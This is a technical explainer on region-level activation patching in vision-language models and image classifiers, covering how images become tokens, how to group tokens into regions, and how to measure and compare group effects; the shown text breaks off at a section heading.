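# Patching image regions instead of single tokens: grouped and hierarchical causal tests in vision and vision-language models

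## Image tokens, activation patching and the cost of testing every token

Region-level patching is a way to find which parts of an image a neural network relies on to produce an answer. It is a method from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. A researcher replaces the internal values that represent part of the image and records how the output changes. The method applies to vision-language models, which take an image and text and write text in reply, and to image classifiers, which only assign a label. A vision-language model represents one image as hundreds or thousands of vectors (lists of numbers). Testing each vector separately is so slow that researchers often replace a whole object or region at once, or start with coarse regions and split only the promising ones.

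### How an image becomes tokens

Most open vision-language models chain a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. Its layers then update these vectors by attention, an operation that lets each position draw in information from other positions. The projector converts the results to the vector length that the language model uses. The language model receives them in one sequence with the vectors for the words of the question, and predicts the answer piece by piece. An image token is the vector that represents one patch inside the model.

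*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced the LLaVA model, puts the first two steps in one line:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the vision encoder, $W$ a trained matrix used as the projector, and $H_v$ the sequence of image tokens. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes the next version, LLaVA-1.5, which replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) and raises the input size to 336 by 336 pixels.

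LLaVA-1.5's encoder divides each 336-by-336-pixel image into patches 14 pixels wide, giving a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches, and the projector maps each patch vector to one token. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, chose the model as a simple baseline partly for this one-to-one mapping. Its successor, LLaVA-NeXT, encodes several views of an image separately, for a total of 2,880 tokens in the configuration that *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes.

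In InternVL3.5, a family of models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a tile of 448 by 448 pixels gives a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 patch vectors. The model merges each 2 by 2 block into one before projection, which leaves a 16 by 16 grid of 256 tokens for the language model. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3.5*, also describe a "Flash" variant that compresses some tiles to 64 tokens. The model splits a large image into several tiles and adds a smaller copy of the whole image, so one object can occupy tokens in two places. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) gives a maximum of 13 tiles, or 3,328 tokens. Experimenters can avoid duplicating objects across tiles by using a single view, as in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), where every image has 256 tokens.

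In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, the number of image tokens depends on the size of the image. According to the Qwen team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model resizes each side of the image to a multiple of 28 pixels, cuts the image into 14-pixel patches, joins the vectors of four adjacent patches and passes them through a two-layer MLP. Each image token in the language model therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels. An image of 448 by 448 pixels gives 256 tokens, and one of 1,792 by 1,792 gives 4,096. Comparing two images token by token requires them to be the same size so that their token grids line up.

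An image token leaving the encoder doesn't represent only its own square of the image, because attention has mixed in information from other patches. Qwen2.5-VL restricts attention in most encoder layers to windows of at most 8 by 8 patches, but four of its 32 layers let every patch attend to every other. Some tokens with unusually large norms, known as register tokens, may hold information about the whole image. The mixing continues in the language model, where a token keeps its position in the sequence but its contents change from layer to layer, so token 200 has to be tested separately at layer 3 and layer 20.

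### Replacing activations

The intermediate vectors that a network computes are its activations. Activation patching replaces chosen activations in one run of a model with those from another run and measures how the output changes. Suppose a photograph shows a yellow banana, an edited copy shows the same banana in blue, and the model is asked for the banana's colour. The run on the original image is the clean run, and the run on the edited image is the counterfactual run (usually called the corrupted run in the literature on text models). In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe three passes through the network. The first runs the clean input and saves the activations, the second runs the counterfactual input, and the third runs the counterfactual input again with selected activations overwritten by the saved ones.

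That third pass is an example of denoising, which puts clean activations into the counterfactual run. Noising instead puts counterfactual activations into the clean run. In the banana example, denoising tests which activations restore the answer "yellow" when the image shows blue bananas, and noising tests which ones remove that answer when the image shows yellow bananas.

Denoising and noising can give quite different maps of which activations matter. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe denoising as a test of whether activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour and noising as a test of whether they are necessary to maintain it. They illustrate the difference with a toy circuit of two components, A and B. If the output needs both, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still wrong.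 If either one is enough to produce the output, denoising either restores it, but noising only one has no effect because the other still produces the output.

Ablation needs no second image because it replaces activations with an uninformative value, such as zeros or an average over many images. Schaumlöffel and colleagues, for example, replaced image tokens at the input to the language model with one average token computed from the ImageNet validation set, a standard collection of photographs. An ablated token loses everything it carried, so an effect shows only that the model used the token for something. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer a counterfactual run because it isolates one difference and tends to leave the network in a more normal state. But patching then tests only that difference. Swapping a yellow banana for a blue one doesn't change the information that a banana is present, so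 a token with no effect may still matter a great deal to the model's recognition of the fruit.

Input masking differs from activation patching, although the maps they produce can look the same. Masking covers pixels before the image enters the model, so every token in the grid may change, including tokens far from the mask. Activation patching leaves the pixels alone and changes only the selected vectors at the selected layer; the rest of the network then responds to them. Schaumlöffel and colleagues changed both inputs and activations in one study. They built a control set by erasing objects from the photographs and filling the gaps with plausible background, and in their ablation experiments they overwrote the object's tokens inside the model. A masked or edited image can also supply the counterfactual run for a patching experiment, but masking alone measures the effect of pixels on the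 whole system. Most published coarse-to-fine searches use masking alone, on image classifiers.

### Measuring the change in the output

For each possible next piece of text, a language model computes a raw score, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The logit difference subtracts the logit of the counterfactual answer from that of the clean answer, here "yellow" minus "blue". Zhang and Nanda rescale the change so that, under denoising, 0 means no improvement on the counterfactual run and 1 means full recovery of the clean one:

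$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

Both they and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommend this measure because a patch that raises the scores of all colour words equally does not change it. However, a patch that damages the model can lower the score of a confident "blue" and so look like support for "yellow", so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately.

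The log probability of the correct answer can be measured without choosing an incorrect answer for comparison, but it stops rising once the model is nearly certain. Plain probability is a worse measure. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. Probability also can't fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments on a text model, the correct answer had an average probability of only 0.03 in the counterfactual run. This left almost no room for a harmful component to lower it, and the measure missed one of two components already known to hurt performance.

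The coarsest measure is the answer flip rate, the share of images on which the patched model gives a different answer. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, counted flips when they patched activations in vision-language models using pairs of images much like the two bananas. Flips are easy to understand and suit large interventions, but they are a poor choice for a sweep over single tokens because a token can shift the score noticeably without changing the answer.

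### Single effects, group effects and interaction

Let $x$ be the clean image, $x'$ the counterfactual image, $m$ the output measure, and $h_i$ the activation of image token $i$ at a chosen layer. Following the definitions that Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give for components of text models, the noising effect of one token is the output with that token overwritten minus the output of the untouched clean run:

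$$E(i) = m\big(x \mid h_i \leftarrow h_i(x')\big) - m(x)$$

With the logit difference as $m$, a negative value means that the token was supporting the clean answer. The group effect of a set $S$ has the same form, except that the patch overwrites all tokens of the set in the same pass:

$$E(S) = m\big(x \mid h_i \leftarrow h_i(x') \text{ for all } i \in S\big) - m(x)$$

Additivity is the assumption that a group effect equals the sum of the effects of its tokens taken singly:

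$$E(S) = \sum_{i \in S} E(i)$$

The interaction is whatever that assumption leaves out:

$$\Delta(S) = E(S) - \sum_{i \in S} E(i)$$

In the toy circuit, the output scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. If the circuit needs both components, noising A alone, B alone or both together has an effect of −1, so the interaction is +1. If either component is enough, noising one has no effect and noising both has an effect of −1, so the interaction is −1.

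The effects of separate patches normally interact to some degree in real networks. Zhang and Nanda patched several adjacent layers at once in GPT-2 XL, a text-only language model, and compared the result with the sum of the single-layer effects. The joint patch typically gave a peak at least 20% higher, and in one setting 75% higher. They suggest that the patched layers may jointly perform a computation that no single layer performs alone, or that patching adjacent layers prevents counterfactual information from leaking back in between them. Their groups consist of layers at one word position, so the percentages do not carry over to groups of image tokens.

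Part of an interaction between patches can also come from the output measure. Suppose the correct one of two answers starts 2 logits behind, and two patches each add exactly 1 logit. Their effects are additive in logits. In probability, either patch alone raises the correct answer from 0.12 to 0.27, and the two together raise it to 0.50, which is 0.08 more than the single gains would predict. Heimersheim and Nanda find most patching effects roughly additive in logits, which is a good reason to use logits when adding or comparing group effects. But the choice of unit does not explain Zhang and Nanda's gap, because they found it across their output measures.

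### The cost of a full sweep

A full sweep measures $E(i)$ for every image token at every layer, and each measurement requires a separate forward pass, one complete computation from input to output. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL has 28 layers in its language model. For an image of 64 by 64 tokens, patching the input to one layer takes 4,096 passes, so mapping all 28 layers for a single pair of images takes 114,688. Averaging over 100 pairs takes 11,468,800 passes, or about 13 days at ten passes a second. The other sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and the older LLaVA-1.5 compare as follows.

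| Model | Image tokens | Language-model layers | Passes per image pair | Passes for 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 576 | 32 | 18,432 | 1.8 million |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 4,096 | 36 | 147,456 | 14.7 million |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4,096 | 28 | 114,688 | 11.5 million |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 4,096 | 80 | 327,680 | 32.8 million |

These figures leave out the vision encoder, where the same Qwen image still consists of 16,384 unmerged patches. Sweeping the encoder's 32 layers would add more than half a million passes per pair. The figures also assume that one pass gives the answer, which isn't true for longer replies such as box coordinates. However, a patched run can reuse the saved computation from all layers before the patch, which roughly halves the work but leaves the number of tests unchanged.

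The researcher also cannot leave the image tokens out. In text-only models, researchers often patch only the last position in the sequence, where the model forms its answer, which takes one pass per layer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried this on vision-language models and flipped 0 to 1% of answers. When they replaced the activations at every position in one layer, 60 to 84% flipped, and in most of the models the image tokens accounted for nearly all of the effect.

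One way to save passes is to use gradients. Kramár and colleagues estimate all the single effects for a pair of inputs from two forward passes and one backward pass, but the estimate can badly underestimate some effects, for instance where positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The other way is to group tokens. Testing 64 blocks of 8 by 8 tokens would cut the 7B sweep from 114,688 passes per pair to 1,792. This works only if a block's effect is a fair indication of the effects of the tokens inside it.

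## Turning image regions into groups of tokens

To patch a region, a researcher first has to turn it into a list of token positions. The list can come from a grid, the colours in the picture, the outline of an object, or properties of the tokens themselves. A badly drawn region gives a misleading group effect. If the region covers only half of a dog, the test measures the effect of removing that half, and the model may still answer correctly from the other half.

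The same list can be used for input masking or activation patching, but the evidence comes from different settings. The studies of object outlines and register tokens ablate tokens inside vision-language models. The study of content-following trees instead masks pixels in image classifiers, and superpixels come from general image processing.

### Fixed squares

The simplest method divides the token grid into square blocks of a chosen width. On LLaVA-1.5's grid of 24 by 24 tokens, blocks three tokens wide give 64 groups of nine. The blocks form a partition, so every token belongs to exactly one block. Some grids don't divide evenly. For example, Qwen2.5-VL would turn a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels into roughly 23 by 17 tokens, so blocks eight tokens wide would leave a strip one token high along the bottom.

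Grouping tokens into fixed squares assumes only that neighbouring tokens carry related evidence, so the edges of a block may cut through an object. An object of 4 by 4 tokens may fall inside a single 8 by 8 block, or it may lie where four blocks meet, with four tokens in each. In the second case, patching one block removes only a quarter of the object, which may have little effect if the model can recognise the rest.

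### Superpixels

A superpixel is a connected patch of pixels of similar colour or texture. Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011), in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, describe an algorithm called SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering). It takes an image of $N$ pixels and a desired number of superpixels, $k$, and returns a label for every pixel:

1. Place $k$ centres on a regular grid, $S = \sqrt{N/k}$ pixels apart. Shift each one to the point in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood where the colour changes least, so that no centre sits on an edge.
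2. Compare each centre with the pixels in a square of side $2S$ around it, and assign each pixel to the closest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Ten rounds are enough for most images.
5. Hand any stray pixels that have become cut off from their superpixel to a neighbouring one.

"Closest" in step 2 takes in both colour and position:

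$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

Here $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ is the distance in pixels, and $m$ is a setting for compactness. With 64 superpixels on an image of 336 by 336 pixels, $S$ is 42 pixels, the width of three LLaVA-1.5 tokens. At the default $m$ of 10, a distance of 21 pixels from a centre counts as much as a colour difference of 5. A larger $m$ makes superpixels more compact, while a smaller one lets them follow edges closely but makes their sizes and shapes irregular.

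Achanta and colleagues compared SLIC with other algorithms on 300 photographs in which people had drawn the outlines. At about 500 superpixels per image, SLIC placed a border within two pixels of 82% of the outlines. Its superpixels spilled over the outlines by an amount equal to 19% of the image area, the lowest figure of the methods compared. These superpixels were only about 18 pixels wide, little more than one LLaVA-1.5 token, so superpixels three tokens wide will probably spill further.

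Superpixel borders also cut through tokens. Assigning each token to the superpixel that covers the largest part of it keeps the groups from overlapping, but the group borders can then be no finer than one token.

Using superpixels assumes that evidence ends where colour or texture changes. This works for a red ball on grass but much less well for a word on a sign, because SLIC may separate the letters from the board and from one another, while the model needs them together. A superpixel may also combine parts of different objects that look alike, such as a white cup and the white tablecloth under it.

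### Trees that follow image content

SLIC divides an image at a single scale, which the researcher sets in advance by choosing $k$. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) explains image classifiers by masking parts of the input. It uses a binary partition tree, whose regions range in size from one pixel to the whole image.

The algorithm builds the tree from the bottom. Each pixel starts as a region of its own, and the algorithm keeps merging the two adjacent regions with the smallest distance until only one region remains. The distance between regions $T_i$ and $T_j$ depends on what they would look like after merging:

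$$\text{dist}(T_i, T_j) = \text{clr}^2 \cdot \text{area} \cdot \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

The term $\text{clr}^2$ is the squared range of values in each colour channel, summed over the channels. An image of $n$ pixels needs $n - 1$ merges. The record of merges, read from the top down, shows how to split the image into two regions, then each of those into two, and so on.

Two single pixels that differ by 60 in each of three colour channels have a distance of 10,800 × 2 × √6, or about 53,000. Two adjacent squares of 10 by 10 pixels that differ by 10 in each channel have a distance of 300 × 200 × √60, or about 465,000. The two pixels merge first despite their sharp contrast. The area term keeps the tree fairly balanced in this way, but small details can join their surroundings early as a result.

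Rashid and colleagues left out parts of the formula in tests on 100 images, using a ResNet-50 classifier and 100 model runs per image. They measured the best overlap between the regions the method highlighted and the object's true outline. The overlap fell by 24% without the colour term and by 4% without the perimeter term. This is good evidence that colour helps the tree find outlines, but weaker evidence about which parts of the image the classifier uses, because the measure is highest when the regions match the whole object, even if the classifier uses only part of it.

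Other hierarchical methods for images halve rectangles along their longer side regardless of content, so they may need many cuts to isolate an irregular object. For activation patching, a tree that follows image content could start from tokens instead of pixels. LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens would need 575 merges, and every region would contain a whole number of tokens. The tree would still assume that colour separates the evidence from the rest of the image. A region that is too large can be divided into the smaller regions below it in the tree, but no region contains two distant objects without also including some of what lies between them.

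### Object masks

An object mask marks every pixel that belongs to an object. People have drawn masks for datasets such as COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, and segmentation models can produce them automatically. Hand-drawn masks contain mistakes, so Schaumlöffel and colleagues first corrected missing objects and coarse outlines in COCO. They also discarded images with more than one instance of the target object, as well as objects that filled less than 0.4% or more than 60% of the image.

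Automatic masks need further processing before they can serve as a partition. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation model, produces a flat set of overlapping masks, so one pixel may belong to both the mask for a shirt and the mask for the person wearing it. Rashid and colleagues suggest painting the masks from largest to smallest, so that the smaller ones stay on top, and then merging neighbouring regions into a tree, but they leave this for future work. Any pixels outside all the masks would also need a background group.

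Researchers who use object masks assume that the evidence lies inside the outline, and they can choose images that make this more likely. Schaumlöffel and colleagues kept an object only if all three of their models found it in the original photograph and missed it once it was removed. Of 6,403 annotated objects, 2,248 remained. In an earlier ablation study, *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied a similar filter, covering the object with noise. Both filters are reasonable ways to exclude objects that a model can guess from context, such as a keyboard inferred from the desk around it, but the results then apply only to objects that the model has to see.

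### From a pixel mask to a set of tokens

Schaumlöffel and colleagues lay the mask over the token grid and select every token whose square contains at least one masked pixel. A stricter majority rule would select a token only if the mask covers more than half of its square.

Suppose the object is a square 30 pixels wide, and its top left corner lies 10 pixels from the top and 10 from the left edge of the image. With tokens 14 pixels wide, it covers these shares of the nine tokens in that corner:

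| | Columns 0–13 | Columns 14–27 | Columns 28–41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows 0–13 | 8% | 29% | 24% |
| Rows 14–27 | 29% | 100% | 86% |
| Rows 28–41 | 24% | 86% | 73% |

The one-pixel rule selects all nine tokens, and the majority rule selects the four of them at the lower right. The object's area equals 4.6 tokens, so about half of the area the one-pixel rule selects is background.

The excess is proportionally much smaller for large objects. Averaged over all alignments with the grid, a square object $w$ pixels wide touches $((w + 13)/14)^2$ tokens. An object 30 pixels wide touches 9.4 tokens, about twice its area. One 150 pixels wide touches 136, 18% more than its area of 115 tokens.

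The majority rule fails on thin objects. An upright lamp post five pixels wide covers at most 36% of any token, so the rule selects no tokens. The one-pixel rule is better for testing whether the object's tokens matter, because it leaves none of them in place. If it gives a large effect for a small object, repeating the test with the majority rule helps show whether the background at the object's edges contributed.

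Schaumlöffel and colleagues also widen or shrink the object's token set by one or two tokens on every side. Widening can capture information about the object that attention in the encoder has carried into neighbouring tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, the original set took up 8% of the grid on average, or about 46 tokens. Widening it by one token raised the share to 14%, and widening it by two raised it to 21%. Shrinking it by one token lowered the share to 3%, and shrinking it by two lowered it to 1%.

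These steps change a small group drastically. A 3 by 3 group grows from nine tokens to 25 when widened once, and shrinks to a single token when narrowed once. Neo and colleagues chose small objects, and the average group grew from 12.6 tokens to 33.4 and then to 60. Narrowing twice entirely removes any group less than five tokens wide. A weak effect from a narrowed group may therefore mean only that the test replaced very few tokens.

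### Resizing, merging and repeated views

The mask needs the same resizing, padding and cropping as the image. For LLaVA-1.5, Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe padding each image to a square, whereas Neo and colleagues describe cropping it. In a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, a point 510 pixels from the left and 110 from the top falls in row 8, column 20 of the token grid if the image is padded at the top and bottom, but in row 6, column 22 if it is cropped centrally. An error of two rows and two columns is enough to miss a small object almost entirely, so the code of the exact model version is worth checking.

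Merging makes tokens coarser. The 30-pixel square from the example above would touch four of Qwen2.5-VL's merged tokens, each 28 pixels wide, and cover at most 41% of any of them. The majority rule would select none of the tokens, and the one-pixel rule would select all four, an area 3.5 times that of the object.

According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, the Qwen family kept its variable resolution and 2 by 2 merging from Qwen2-VL to Qwen3-VL. However, *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for reading long texts as images, gives a patch width of 16 pixels for Qwen3-VL in place of 14, so a merged token covers 32 by 32 pixels instead of 28 by 28. An image of 896 by 896 pixels therefore becomes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL, and a list of the tokens that cover a region in one model doesn't fit the other. Within Qwen2.5-VL, an object that fills 1% of the picture occupies about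 three tokens at 448 by 448 pixels and 41 at 1,792 by 1,792.

Models that use several views of an image need a mask for each view. *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (2026) describes a LLaVA-type model that uses four tiles and a smaller overview. For a 672 by 672 image, an object 60 pixels wide in the tiles is 30 pixels wide in the overview, so it will touch about 27 tokens in the tiles and about nine in the overview. Patching only one of these sets leaves a complete copy of the object in the other.

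Schaumlöffel and colleagues therefore mapped the mask to both the tiles and the thumbnail in InternVL3.5. Widening the mask by one token raised the object's share from 13% to 23% in the thumbnail, but only from 10% to 14% in the tiles, where each token covers a smaller part of the scene. Widening both by the same distance would require enlarging the mask in pixels before mapping it to tokens.

### Groups defined by sequence position or norm

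Some groups depend on the tokens' position in the sequence. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, sort tokens into seven categories for activation patching. Three are visual: the tokens before, within, and after the object that the question asks about. The other four are early text tokens, the text tokens that name the object, late text tokens, and the last token.

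The order matters because each position in the language model can draw information only from itself and earlier positions. Only tokens after the object can therefore pick up information about it from the object's tokens there. This is a good reason to use the early tokens as the control group, as Li and colleagues do. The control is imperfect because attention in LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder runs in both directions and may already have carried information about the object into the early tokens.

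"Before" and "after" follow the reading order of the grid, row by row. Suppose the object fills a 3 by 3 block in rows 10 to 12 and columns 5 to 7 of a 24 by 24 grid. Then 220 tokens come before its first token, 305 come after its last, and 42 tokens beside the object are in neither category. The categories also assume that a token's place in the sequence matches a place in the image. That holds for LLaVA-1.5, one of the two models that Li and colleagues traced. The other, Qwen-VL-Chat, belongs to the first Qwen-VL generation, which used a cross-attention adapter to compress the image to a fixed number of tokens. Each of these tokens can draw on the whole image, so it is less clear what an object token is.

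Register tokens can be grouped by norm, the length of a token's vector. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found them in DINOv2 and several other vision encoders. Around 2% of DINOv2's tokens had norms about ten times as large as the rest, mostly in uniform background areas. Simple classifiers trained on single tokens identified an ordinary token's position 42% of the time and a high-norm token's position 23% of the time. They identified the make of a car in the image 85% of the time from a high-norm token, but only 11% of the time from an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the encoder reuses uninformative squares to store information about the whole image.

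Grouping tokens by norm assumes that a few background tokens hold information from elsewhere in the picture. Such tokens also complicate every spatial grouping, because a patch of empty sky may contain a register token, and replacing that patch could remove information about the aeroplane next to it.

The threshold for counting a token as an outlier is partly arbitrary. Darcet and colleagues chose a norm of 150 by eye for DINOv2 and warn that the value can vary between models. Neo and colleagues used two standard deviations from the mean, which gave 3.1 tokens per image in LLaVA-1.5. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) takes the top 2% in each model, which would average about 12 tokens per image on the same grid and would always select some, even in a model without real outliers. Where norms are measured can also matter. Darcet and colleagues measured them as tokens left the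 encoder, while Neo and colleagues measured them after the projector.

A token with a large norm may not hold global information. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examined register tokens added to image generators. The highest-norm registers were the least useful for identifying the image's class, with about 2% accuracy, while some others reached 90%. Image generators are different from the models considered here, but the result is a good reason to test what high-norm tokens contain before treating them as a summary of the image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the large norms to a small set of neurons in the encoder, which may eventually offer a better way to define these tokens than a norm cut-off.

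### Keeping group sizes comparable

Larger groups tend to have larger effects regardless of where the evidence is in the image. They are more likely to include a token that matters, and replacing more activations disturbs the model more. When Neo and colleagues replaced five random tokens in LLaVA-1.5 with an average token, the object never disappeared from the model's description. When they replaced 250 random tokens, it disappeared in 24% of cases.

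An object group therefore needs a control group of the same size. Schaumlöffel and colleagues compared object tokens, which made up 8% of the grid, with 8% chosen at random and with the 8% ranked highest by Integrated Gradients, which estimates each token's importance from gradients. Neo and colleagues compared an average of 33.4 object and neighbouring tokens with 40 tokens in each control group, which slightly favours the controls. Matching the number in each image is safer than matching the average, because object sizes vary so much.

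A control set of random tokens can match an object in number but not in shape. An object mask removes a solid block, whereas random tokens are scattered across the grid, and the neighbours left in place may hold much the same information. Moving a copy of the mask to another part of the image matches both number and shape. The control should also avoid blank padding. When LLaVA-1.5 pads a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, six of the 24 rows are blank, so a random draw from the whole grid would take a quarter of its tokens from them on average.

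The position categories of Li and colleagues are harder to balance in size. In the example above, the control group has 220 tokens and the object group has nine. If the object group has the larger effect despite being smaller, the result is more convincing. If the control group has the larger effect, its size alone could explain it. An object in the top row may leave almost no tokens for the control group.

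Dividing a group effect by the number of tokens does not fix this, because the effect may not be spread evenly across them. If one token in a group of 46 produces the whole effect, adding 35 irrelevant neighbours cuts the average by more than 40% without changing the group effect. To test whether an object's surroundings matter, a researcher can patch only the ring of tokens around the object and compare the effect with that of patching an equally large ring elsewhere in the image.

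## Replacing the activations of a whole region

Patching a region works like patching a single token, except that it replaces the activations at every position in the region during one forward pass. The effect depends on the replacement values, which of the two runs receives them, and the layer where they are inserted.

### The intervention step by step

Suppose a photograph shows a red car in front of a house, an edited copy shows the same car in green, and the question is "What colour is the car?" Testing the car's tokens in LLaVA-1.5 takes seven steps:

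1. Run the model on both images with the same question, and save the activations of the image tokens at every layer of interest.
2. Choose the set $S$ of token positions, here those that the car's mask touches.
3. Choose a layer, or a range of layers.
4. Choose the direction. Noising puts the green car's activations into the run on the red car, and denoising does the reverse.
5. Start the receiving run again and, at each chosen layer, overwrite the vectors at all positions in $S$.
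6. Let the model compute everything else as usual.
7. Subtract the output of the same run without the patch.

For denoising over a set of layers $L$, the group effect is

$$E_{\text{denoise}}(S, L) = m\big(x' \mid h_i^{\ell} \leftarrow h_i^{\ell}(x) \text{ for all } i \in S,\ \ell \in L\big) - m(x')$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of token $i$ at layer $\ell$. Exchanging $x$ and $x'$ gives the noising effect. As a test of the code, patching a run with its own saved activations should leave the output unchanged.

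The positions in $S$ have to show the same part of the scene in both images, which is easy to get wrong when the edit moves objects. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026), for example, studies questions about left and right by patching between an original and a "mirror-swapped" case. If an edit mirrors a whole image 24 tokens wide, an object in columns 2 to 4 moves to columns 19 to 21. Patching columns 2 to 4 would then replace the object with whatever was in columns 19 to 21 of the original.

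The direction of patching matters for a region partly because the vision encoder has already spread information beyond the region's edges. In noising, the tokens around the car may still carry traces of red, which help the model keep its original answer, and in denoising they may carry traces of green. In both cases, the measured effect can be smaller than the car's real contribution. Widening the mask reduces this error. A large gap between the two directions can also reveal redundant evidence.

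### What to put in the region

The replacement values determine what the test removes. The common choices are:

| Replacement | What the region loses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One average token | All its content | Every token in the region becomes identical |
| Gaussian noise | All its content, if the noise is strong enough | The vectors are unlike any the model normally receives |
| Activations from a blank image | All its content except position | The model may treat a white area as something to describe |
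| Activations from an inpainted image without the object | The object, with plausible background in its place | Inpainting can leave traces or add new objects |
| Activations from an image with one attribute edited | Only that attribute, such as the car's colour | The test misses everything else about the object |

In an inpainted image, an image generator has repainted a chosen area. If the question is whether the photograph contains a car, the image without the car is the right counterfactual. For the question about colour, the image with the green car is better, because removing the car might lead the model to name the colour of the house.

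In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024), Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues compared Gaussian noise with more natural counterfactuals in activation patching on vision-language models. They took pairs of photographs that differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. They also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint part of a photograph, so that a man sitting on sand became a man sitting on a chair. In BLIP, an older vision-language model, restoring clean activations gave very similar maps for both kinds of pair, with large effects in the early and middle MLP layers. With Gaussian noise, only the last layer stood out.

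Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that noise is unreliable, partly because earlier work on text models also found the middle layers important. That is weak support, since nobody knows the correct map for BLIP. The agreement between the photographed and repainted pairs is better evidence because it suggests that flaws in the repainting didn't cause the result. However, the maps show effects at text positions, not how well each replacement works inside an image region. Repainted pairs are more practical for patching regions because the rest of the scene stays in place, whereas the puppy and the goat come from different photographs and may not occupy the same tokens.

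The type of blank image may matter less. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared white, black, average colour, noise and blurred noise as the blank for image classifiers. The choice hardly changed its measures of how well a map predicts the classifier's behaviour. But a classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, whereas a vision-language model asked about colour might well answer "white" because the blank is white.

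### Noise on every image token

In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) investigated which layers LLaVA and a multimodal version of Phi-2 use to answer factual questions about photographs, such as which city a building is in. They began with the standard method for text models, which adds Gaussian noise to the words that name the subject, usually fewer than five tokens, and then restores clean activations in one place at a time to see which restorations bring back the correct answer.

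With photographs, Basu and colleagues had to add noise to all 576 image tokens in LLaVA, or 729 in Phi-2, and to the words that refer to the image, such as "this building". Restoring clean activations then did not bring the answer back at any location, even when they restored ten neighbouring layers at once, so the method found no causal states. They attribute this to the large amount of noise.

They therefore changed the question instead of the image. Replacing "this building" with "Taj Mahal" lets the model answer without using the photograph. Restoring activations from the original question now had clear effects. In LLaVA, the first four MLP layers mattered most. Restoring a single layer was enough to show this, but restoring three at a time gave more consistent results.

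This procedure can't measure what an image region contributes. LLaVA's usual prompt puts the image before the question, so changing the question doesn't affect the image tokens' activations, and patching them between the two runs changes nothing. For the image tokens, Basu and colleagues measured attention instead. They found that the words referring to the image attended most strongly to roughly the last 36 of LLaVA's 576 image tokens, and suggested that these tokens summarise the image. But those tokens are also the bottom row and a half of the grid and the closest ones to the question, and strong attention to them doesn't show that the answer depends on them.

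Adding noise to every image token can still produce useful results. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in five models, including Qwen3-VL and two sizes of InternVL3, in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. Their noise had three times the standard deviation of the clean image tokens. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present fell to roughly 50%, which is chance. They then restored one attention or MLP sublayer at a time. In each model, 26 to 48 sublayers had clearly different effects on correct answers and on answers that reported an absent object.

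A further experiment suggests that the link between these sublayers and false reports is not just an artefact of the noise. Liu and colleagues weakened the sublayers while the models processed intact images, and false reports fell by 40 to 76%. Weakening the same number of random sublayers did not reduce false reports.

Several differences could explain why Liu and colleagues found effects where Basu and colleagues had not. Basu and colleagues added noise to words as well as image tokens and restored one position at a time, which left hundreds of noisy tokens in place. They also measured the probability of an open answer such as "Seattle", which can stay close to zero while its logit rises. Liu and colleagues added noise only to the image, restored the output of a whole sublayer and measured the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no". The null result from Basu and colleagues in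 2024 is therefore good evidence against one procedure, but not against using noise in general. Both groups added noise to the entire image, so their results can show which layers matter but not which image regions.

### Editing one property of one region

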